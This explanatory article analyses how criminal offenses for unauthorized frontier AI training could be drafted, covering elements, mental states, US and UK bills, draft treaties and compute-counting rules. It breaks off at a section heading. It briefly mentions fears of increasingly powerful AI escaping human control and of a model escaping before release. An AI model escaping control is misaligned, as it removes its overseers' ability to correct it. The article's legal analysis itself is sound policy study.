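# Designing criminal offenses for unauthorized frontier AI training and compute use

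## What is a criminal offense made of, and which parts of AI training could one cover?

Criminal offenses for unauthorized AI training are proposed crimes that would let a court convict people for building an AI system without permission, even if the system never hurts anyone. They are part of wider plans to cap or license the training of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and several bills and draft treaties now include them. Most of these plans limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a limit is called a compute threshold and might be set at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers in the European Union already use a compute threshold to decide which models need extra regulatory attention, mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, according to *Defending Compute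 Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

Making it a crime to exceed a threshold would be a further step. US federal criminal law currently deals with what people do with AI. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the president told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that nothing in section 3 of the order authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing new models. A training crime would therefore need a new statute, and probably a new licensing system for people to violate.

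### The elements

A criminal statute is in effect a list of facts, called elements, all of which the prosecution must prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute produced in 1962 and that some 34 US states have drawn on, divides elements into conduct, surrounding circumstances and results. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) gives an example from a court. If it were a crime to jaywalk at 2 p.m., jaywalking would be the conduct and the hour would be the circumstance. Homicide also requires a result, which is a person's death.

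The simplest version of the offense is training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a license. Training is the conduct, and the missing license is a circumstance. The prosecution does not have to prove a harmful result, or even that the model works. The compute threshold is harder to classify, because a drafter could treat it as a circumstance (the size of the run) or as a result (the total the run reaches). The choice matters because, under the Code, a person knows a circumstance if she is aware that it exists, but knows a result only if she is aware that it is practically certain to follow. Early in a run, the total is only a forecast. A US federal crime also needs a link to one of Congress's constitutional powers, usually the power over interstate commerce. The trade in chips and cloud services would probably supply that link.

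Conduct normally means a voluntary act, but an omission or possession can also suffice. An omission counts where the law imposes a duty to act, as with the federal crime of not reporting child abuse. Possession counts if the holder knowingly acquired the thing, or knew that he controlled it for long enough to have got rid of it. A crime of not reporting a training run would rest on an omission, and the Supreme Court has limited such crimes. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), it reversed a conviction for staying in Los Angeles without registering as a convicted person, because the failure to register was "wholly passive" and nothing would have alerted the defendant to the duty. Courts have mostly upheld later registration laws, in one case because the defendant plainly knew that he had to register.

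Legislatures can also punish people before the main offense happens, though never for intent alone. Attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, and conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it.

### The mental element

Two people can do the same thing and deserve very different treatment, so most crimes also require a mental element (mens rea), which is something the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. The Code has four levels of mental element, with strict liability below them. Here is how each applies to an engineer whose training run goes over the limit.

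| Level | What the prosecution must show | The engineer and the 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The outcome was her conscious object | She sized the run in order to beat the limit |
| Knowledge | She was aware of the fact, or practically certain of the outcome | She only wanted a good model, but her own plan put the total over the limit |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She saw a real chance of going over and let the job continue |
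| Negligence | She should have been aware of such a risk | She never added up the total, and a careful engineer would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing about her state of mind on that element | The total alone is enough |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary mistake would not count as either. A statute can set the required mental state separately for each element of an offense. For example, it could require that the defendant knew a training run was large without requiring any mental state about whether a license existed.

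If a statute names no mental state for an element, the Code requires the prosecution to show at least recklessness. If the statute names a mental state without tying it to a particular element, that mental state applies to all the important elements unless a contrary purpose is clear. A person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it is false. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, but a person has a defense if she reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong.

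None of this binds Congress. Federal statutes use dozens of mental-state terms without common definitions, so the same word can mean different things in different statutes. For example, "willfully" often means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful in some general sense, but not always. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) describes strict liability as a limited category, generally for things so dangerous that people are supposed to expect regulation, such as explosives and toxic substances. It is debatable whether a rack of AI chips would lead anyone to expect regulation in the same way.

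### Proof, penalties and fair notice

Each element a drafter adds is another fact the prosecution must prove to a demanding standard. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime". A family court judge had found against a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. The judge conceded that the evidence might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but applied the civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. If a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an element of an offense, a jury must therefore be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that the training run used at least that much computation.

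A civil penalty avoids this. It is a sum of money that an agency or court can impose on a lower standard of proof and without a conviction. A license condition is a duty attached to a permission, such as a duty to let inspectors in, and a holder who breaches it can lose the permission. One set of facts can lead to all of these, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997). A federal bank regulator accused John Hudson and two colleagues at small Oklahoma banks of arranging loans to other people that were really for Hudson. They settled, paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking unless regulators let them back in. Three years later they were indicted on 22 counts over the same loans. They argued that the Constitution forbids punishing anyone twice. The Court disagreed, because Congress had meant the earlier sanctions to be civil and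 only "the clearest proof" could override that. It added that losing a privilege granted by the government has not historically been considered criminal punishment. On this reasoning, an AI developer could lose its license, pay a civil penalty and still face trial over a single run. Congress could let an agency set the threshold, though only Congress may set the criminal penalty.

A criminal law must also give people fair notice of what it forbids. American courts strike down a statute as vague if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits or if it is so loose that it encourages arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second problem more important. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) describes cases in which courts struck down outright a duty to show police "credible and reliable" identification, and found a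 ban on drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones too vague in a case where scientists disagreed about whether the substance qualified. Vagueness challenges are still hard to win, and drafters can make them harder by listing specifics or requiring proof of a guilty state of mind. The test may not reliably predict how judges will rule, since Johnson (2023) argues that it "hardly explains the outcomes or rationales" of the Supreme Court's own cases.

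### What happens in a training run

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. Software shows the model a batch of data, measures how far off its output was, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Thousands of specialized chips, connected by a fast network, split the arithmetic. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights so engineers can stop a run and resume it later, even on different machines.

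In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This has traditionally taken most of the compute. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and may need only a few machines for a few hours. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, and have used more and more compute on it. A law that covered only pre-training would miss it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty,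 sets one limit for training runs and another for "post-training" runs (the later stages), and would require governments to report runs above a lower threshold before they start.

AI chips come from a very narrow supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Further down the chain there are many more people to regulate: cloud providers that own chips and rent them out by the hour, developers who design and carry out the training, and investors who pay for it. Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the controls in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and those controls cover nearly all of these groups. They include tracking chips from the factory,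 registering where chips are, making cloud providers check who their customers are, licensing developers, and requiring an authority's approval before training. Each control creates a duty, and a legislature could make it a crime to breach that duty.

### One project, from chips to weights

Suppose a country has enacted the bare offense of training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a license. Larkfield, a developer, has no license. Ines Dahl is its lead engineer, the investment firm Tansley Partners is its funder, and Coldharbour is a cloud provider.

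In January Larkfield spends Tansley's money on 2,000 Nvidia H100s, the AI chip usually used as the unit of computing capacity (other chips are counted in "H100-equivalents"). So far Larkfield looks much like any other large buyer of chips, such as a film studio or a weather service. For this to be a crime, the law would need something more than the purchase, such as a duty to register chips, a cap on how many a company may hold, or proof of what Larkfield wanted them for. Paying for the chips is also ordinary business for Tansley until a prosecutor can show what the firm knew, or that it had agreed to an unlicensed run, which would be conspiracy.

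In March, Coldharbour agrees to rent Larkfield another 10,000 H100s for a month. Coldharbour can see how many chips Larkfield uses, for how long and with how much power, but it usually cannot see what the code is for. A supply offense would apply to Coldharbour. The legislature could limit the offense to providers who knowingly serve a barred project, or extend it to those who never checked who the customer was.

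On April 1, Dahl starts pre-training. If the law required approval before any large run, she would commit the offense as soon as the run began, and the prosecution would have to prove how large the run was meant to be. Under the bare offense, she has not yet committed the crime. She may be guilty of attempting it, but only if she intends to exceed the limit.

Pre-training finishes after 26 days. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice, so 10,000 of them have done about 9 × 10^24, just short of the threshold. Larkfield copies the weights to its own 2,000 chips for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At the same rate, those chips add the remaining 10^24 in about two weeks, and the total passes 10^25 one night in mid-May, when nobody is at a keyboard. Dahl's absence at that moment would not protect her under the Code, where it is enough that her conduct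 includes a voluntary act, because she started the job and left it running. She would do better to argue that the two stages were separate runs, each under the limit. Coldharbour's position is odder because its machines did nine-tenths of the work but had stopped before any threshold was crossed.

In June an inspector writes to ask what the chips were used for. Larkfield falsely answers that they were running weather simulations, and Dahl deletes the logs. A legislature could punish the lie and the deletion whatever the true compute total was, so prosecutors would not have to prove that total. If Larkfield had not said anything, its silence would be an offense only if it had a duty to report.

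By July, the project has produced a file of model weights, several hundred gigabytes in size, that fits on a drive in Dahl's coat pocket. A possession offense could cover Larkfield for as long as it keeps the file. If Larkfield posts the weights online, an offense of sharing them could cover that too. But thousands of strangers may then download copies without knowing how much compute went into training them, and the possession offense might cover all of them as well.

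## Which bills and draft treaties would make AI training a crime?

Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in the US Senate and one in the UK House of Commons, would make it a crime to develop certain AI systems. Neither has become law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Both target superintelligence, roughly AI that can outdo or overpower people, though their definitions differ. Other bills would punish conduct related to training, such as trading AI technology with China, or rely on fines. Draft treaties would require governments to ban large training runs but leave most of the criminal law to each country.

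### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, in a press release that described it as "forthcoming" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill about three weeks later, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Its Senate number is S. 5493.

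The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence and any system with one of six listed precursor capabilities, which the bill treats as steps towards superintelligence. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and lasts until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules. After that, companies could develop advanced AI under a federal charter. The pause therefore comes closest to the simple offense of training above a compute threshold without a license. The ban applies regardless of the size of the training run, so it would cover even a small model with a listed capability.

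A person who breaks either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* after the bill was introduced. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. Sanders and Casar, in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also apply the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. Under that wording, a developer who tried and failed to get around the pause would face the same maximum as one who succeeded.

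The offense seems broader in the introduced text than in the summary. In the summary, Sanders and Casar would forbid people to "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. Del Schlangen, who criticizes the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the introduced text also forbids possessing or funding such a system, counts purely internal use as deployment, and extends all of this to systems with even one precursor capability. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

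These additions cover many more people. In the Larkfield example, the summary would have covered the developer and perhaps its lead engineer, Ines Dahl. Under the introduced text, Tansley Partners could be guilty because it paid for the project, and anyone who knowingly kept a copy of the weights might be guilty of possession, provided the model had a listed capability. Coldharbour, the cloud provider, neither funded the project nor kept the model, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it helped develop the system or use the general law on aiding a crime.

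Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned capabilities. The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop current development, but the ban, unlike the pause, is meant to be permanent. If the leading models already have a banned capability, the new department would have few frontier systems left to charter unless developers could first remove that capability. Under the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company would still possess the forbidden system while doing that work, so it would need a clear exemption from the possession offense.

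The bill has little prospect of passing soon. It conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development and the Republican majority in Congress, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In a November interview, Casar said a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. That bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that Schlangen notes the current bill uses only once and never defines.

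### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favor of a new law.

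Most of what is known about the bill's offenses comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a full draft from May 2026. The introduced version appears to be close to it. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition of superintelligence that differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" instead of "capabilities") and confirms that the bill has new criminal offenses, with large fines or imprisonment. But MPs often introduce bills of this kind with little more than a title and publish the full text shortly before the main debate, so the exact prison terms and fines could still change.

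In the May draft, the most serious offense is intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Deploying or operating a superintelligent system is also an offense, but only if done intentionally. Each carries up to life in prison. At least for intentional development, hoping to produce benefits or following a company's voluntary safety policy is no defense. The prohibitions also bind the Crown, so government laboratories would not be exempt.

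Another offense, with the same maximum sentence, covers work on an "accelerant", meaning a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The home secretary would have to list automated AI research as an accelerant. Suppose a researcher sets AI agents to choose, build and test new training methods, and nobody approves the plan before each main stage. She could face life imprisonment even if every model the agents trained was small and harmless. AI companies already use their models for a good deal of research, so their legal risk would depend on how closely people direct the work. The offense requires an intention to automate research, but not an intention to build superintelligence.

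The draft sets no limit on training compute. Larkfield would not commit an offense merely by exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and a prosecutor would have to show what the project was designed to do or what risks it ran. The draft's compute provisions are mainly about monitoring. The home secretary could require major suppliers of AI computing power to keep a register of their customers and report how they divide their capacity. Suppliers of any size would have to report a customer they knew or suspected was using their chips for an offense.

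If Coldharbour failed to keep the register or make a report, it would face a civil penalty instead of a conviction. That is surprisingly mild for a bill that includes life sentences, since these records may be the government's best chance of finding a secret project early. The penalties are harsher for people who deceive or resist the government. Concealing information, obstructing an inspector, or failing without reasonable excuse to obey a notice that suspends a project is a crime with a maximum of two years in prison. Neglecting officially prescribed precautions is also a crime, but the only punishment is a fine, which the home secretary would set later.

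An organization convicted of the most serious offenses could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The UK communications regulator can impose civil penalties up to the same maximum under the Online Safety Act 2023. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes £180 million. The draft also allows a fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the offense continues, so a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion plus about £1.4 million a day. A well-funded start-up with no sales would face at most £18 million and no daily fine. Larkfield might regard that as a project cost, although the court would also have to order the forfeiture of its models and equipment.

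Prison is therefore the main threat to people at young companies, and the draft applies it widely. An individual who is even partly responsible for someone else's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it herself. To use the special defense, she must show that she did not intend to take part in an offense, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Dahl would find it hard to meet this standard, and so might a junior engineer who had suspicions but said nothing. Judges would have to consider each person's role and seniority, but only at sentencing.

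The draft would require the home secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents and a whistleblowing scheme with immunity for people who acted in good faith. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the regulations for these schemes could take six months. For up to three months, an engineer might therefore be exposed to a life sentence without these protections.

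The bill has other drafting errors. The penalty for neglecting precautions refers to an offense under section 13(7), but the offense is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) covers how often the government must review its own risk assessment. Errors like this are easy to fix before the bill becomes law. After that, English judges can correct an obvious mistake in a statute, but they are more cautious when the correction would expose someone to punishment.

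The offenses in ControlAI's draft apply only where a substantial part of the work happens in the UK. A manager abroad can be guilty of directing a British project, but the offenses don't cover a British engineer who moves the whole project to another country. To address this, another part of the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13, 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government opposes it, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. But ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on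 superintelligent AI* on the day the bill was introduced. In October, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems. The clause would reach further than Sobel's bill because, as Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, these powers would apply to companies anywhere in the world.

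### Bills and laws that stop short of a training crime

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed long prison terms for AI work before Sanders did, but his aim was to separate American AI from China's. In January 2025 he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of American AI technology to it. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with certain Chinese partners. Willful violations of the trade bans would carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Training a model in the United States with no Chinese involvement would not be an offense under the bill, whatever the model's size. The bill has not become law.

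Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in June 2022, came closer to a general criminal law for AI, but it would not have made training a dangerous model a crime in itself. It would have made it a crime to possess or use personal information to develop an AI system while knowing or believing that someone had obtained the information through an offense. It would also have made it a crime to make a system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then happened.

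The maximum sentence for these Canadian offenses was five years less a day, just short of the five years that would have given defendants a constitutional right to a jury trial. Companies would have faced fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. For breaches of the Act's ordinary regulatory duties, the maximum company fine was lower and due diligence was a defense. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

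Other proposals in Congress focus on review by a regulator. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*) would have created that office in the Commerce Department. Senators introduced the bill in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million per day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill is still in committee.

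By December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Blocking a model or holding its developer liable is not in itself a criminal penalty. A rule about release would also come too late to stop a model from escaping, or someone from stealing it, while it is still inside the company.

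The US states with frontier AI laws rely on civil penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these states requires a license to train a model, so a developer can lawfully carry out a training run of any size if it publishes the required documents and files the required reports.

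California's legislators had earlier considered a criminal penalty in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. An early version would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. That would have punished only lying to the state, a much more modest crime than any in the Sanders or Sobel bills. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties after the industry objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

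### What the draft treaties ask of governments

A treaty does not normally create a crime that a prosecutor can charge. In both the US and the UK, the legislature would have to pass a criminal statute to carry it out. A treaty can explicitly require such a statute. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member country must forbid people on its territory to do what the treaty bans, "including enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity", and must apply those laws to its citizens abroad.

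The draft treaties on AI are less specific about crime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would require each government to ban training runs above its compute thresholds. Governments would also have to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities and prohibit research that could undermine the limits, such as work on much more efficient training methods. For the research ban, the draft requires governments to set penalties that are proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter people, passing new legislation if necessary. A government could choose prison or a heavy civil penalty. It would also have to decide whether funders and cloud providers could be liable, and what they would need to have known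 to be liable.

This flexibility could make the treaty easier to sign, since countries' systems of criminal law differ widely, but it could also create safe havens. One country might make an illegal run punishable by 20 years in prison while another imposed a fine that a rich company would willingly pay. Both could claim to have banned such runs. Inspectors could check whether chips were in the right place, but other governments would find it harder to prove that a penalty was too light to deter anyone.

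Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler agreement in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It would mainly ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of training compute. They also proposed emergency response plans, protection for whistleblowers and negotiations for an international agency to enforce the treaty. The cap defines what governments must prevent, but it is not a complete criminal offense because it lacks a mental element and a sentence. ControlAI's British draft has detailed offenses and sentences, but relies on a project's purpose and risks instead of a compute cap.

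Copying a treaty's wording into a criminal statute can criminalize conduct the treaty was not aimed at. Congress largely copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, and federal prosecutors then used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the statute to cover a local assault. A treaty can define its subject broadly so that states have no room to cheat, but if a legislature reuses a broad definition of forbidden AI research in its criminal code, it could make a graduate student's research a crime.

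The main texts compare as follows. The figures for the UK bill come from the May draft.

| Text | Conduct | Who could be liable | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system; breaking the pause | People and companies | Intention or recklessness | 20 years in prison; dissolution of a company | Introduced September 2026; not law |
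| UK bill: superintelligence | Developing it or facilitating its development; deploying or operating it | People, organizations and contributors | Intention; recklessness also suffices for development | Life; £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines | Introduced September 2026; government opposed |
| UK bill: accelerants | Automated AI research | People, organizations and contributors | Intention | Same as for superintelligence | Same bill |
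| Decoupling Act (US) | Importing or exporting AI technology to or from China | People and companies | Willfulness | 20 years and $1 million | Introduced January 2025; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada) | Using unlawfully obtained personal data; releasing a system that causes serious harm | People and companies | Knowledge or belief about the data; knowledge or recklessness about the harm | Five years less a day; C$25 million or 5% of revenue | Lapsed January 2025 |
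| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Failing to comply with the federal evaluation program | Developers | None named | No upper limit; at least $1 million per day | In committee |
| California and New York laws | Failing to publish a framework or report incidents | Large developers | Civil penalty, so no criminal mental element | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
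| MIRI draft treaty | Training above the limits; restricted research | Governments must bind people under their control | Left to each country | Left to each country, but research penalties must deter | Proposal |
| Miotti and Wasil treaty | Developing systems above a compute cap | Governments must enforce the cap | Left to each country | Left to each country | Proposal |

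## Can an amount of computing be an element of a crime?

The pause in the Sanders bill and the training ban in MIRI's draft treaty both depend on a count of computing operations. No meter records this count, so engineers have to calculate it, and near the limit their assumptions could determine whether someone goes to prison. The most detailed counting rules so far are in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the law that contains the EU's compute threshold.

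### Two ways to calculate the total

One method calculates the amount of computing from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the share of that peak they achieved. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so utilization is often around 40 percent. At that utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the figure used in the Larkfield example. A thousand H100s at that rate reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen would need about five years.

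The other method estimates the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the weights) × the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. The factor is 6 because passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

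The two methods need different evidence. Dahl deleted Larkfield's logs, but Coldharbour would still have bills for 10,000 chips over 26 days, and anyone with the weights can count the parameters. That isn't enough to calculate the total by either method, because the bills don't record the chips' utilization and the number of training tokens can't be read from the weights.

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and prosecutors can prove only that 1,000 H100s ran for 29 days. The run was a crime if the chips averaged 50 percent utilization, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but not if they averaged 30 percent, for a total of 7.4 × 10^23. Even specialists can get such calculations wrong. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates in its commentary that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. That is correct at peak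 speed, but at 40 percent utilization it would take 18 days.

The number format also affects the count. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so changing the format can nearly double the total from the same chips in the same month. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally. MIRI's draft uses the actual count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A statute that counted only 16-bit equivalents might treat an 8-bit operation as half an operation, so a run of 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count as 8 × 10^24 and be lawful.

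The formula based on parameters is ambiguous for the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, close to the 3 × 10^24 that the MIRI researchers cite. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25. If a statute used the formula without saying which parameters to count, V3's total could be well under a limit of 10^25 or about six times that limit.

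Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may use an estimate it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether to notify a regulator, but it would cause problems in a criminal trial. If the limit were 10^25 and the prosecution's expert estimated 1.1 × 10^25, the true figure could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24. The estimate would have to reach about 1.43 × 10^25 before even the low end of the margin exceeded the limit. The margin would not help a developer who had used ten times the limit. But a developer who knows the limit has a reason to stop just short of it, so there could be many close cases.

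A legislature could avoid arguments about utilization by limiting chip time instead. At 40 percent utilization, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 7 million H100-hours, and prosecutors could prove chip time directly from a cloud provider's bills. But a developer that used its chips inefficiently would reach the limit with less training, and someone would have to publish a conversion rate for each new chip.

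All of these calculations depend on accurate records. Existing rules rely on developers to report their own figures, but a person running an illegal project is unlikely to do so accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it reviewed had an independent technical way to check these figures.

### What goes into the total

To give fair notice, a statute would also have to specify which computing counts toward the total. The European Commission starts from a broad rule that includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count because they change the model's weights. The model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning presumably count too, though a defendant might dispute including attempts from which the model learned nothing.

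Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The computing used to generate it counts toward the total unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the internet. In a criminal statute, this exemption could become a loophole, since a developer might publish its synthetic data and then subtract the computing used to generate it.

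Developers can leave out safety tests, exploratory research, failed synthetic-data experiments whose results they discard, and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers. Work lost in a crash is harder to classify. If a cluster loses three days of work and restarts from a saved copy, the hardware method will normally include those days, but the parameter formula will not.

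MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, so a run above 10^24 FLOP would break the ban even if the model turned out useless and the developer deleted it. The treaty is meant to prevent large runs, whereas the Commission is classifying finished models. An offense defined only as "training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP" could cover every run above that threshold or only those that produce a finished model, and a defendant whose run failed would have a good argument that there was never a model.

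The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent". The Commission does not count the computing that trained the parent. But a developer that builds on an existing model's weights must count all the computing that went into them. A university group that downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about six days on 1,000 H100s, would therefore exceed the 10^25 limit. A company that distills a 10^26 FLOP model into a small student may stay far below the limit and still end up with a more capable system than the university group's.

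MIRI's draft caps post-training at 10^23, counting only new computing. According to the commentary, this cap is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the draft defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, which would include the later stages of training a new model. A developer could use 5 × 10^23 for pre-training and 2 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, stay below the main limit of 10^24, and still violate the post-training ban as worded. Governments could resolve this ambiguity in negotiations, but if a legislature copied the wording into a criminal statute, an engineer might have to argue over its meaning at trial.

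The statute also needs to define when the count of computing starts and ends. The AI Act refers to activities before a model's deployment, but companies keep training models after release and sell the results as new versions. If the count never restarts, almost any long-lived product will eventually exceed the threshold, but if it restarts with each run, developers can split their work into smaller runs to stay under it.

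The European Commission's answers are not binding law. Its *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively and that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary". The Commission also says that its list of exclusions may change as technology develops. A criminal statute could borrow most of these rules, but it would have to fix them in a binding text before the conduct it punishes takes place.

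### The numbers in laws and treaties

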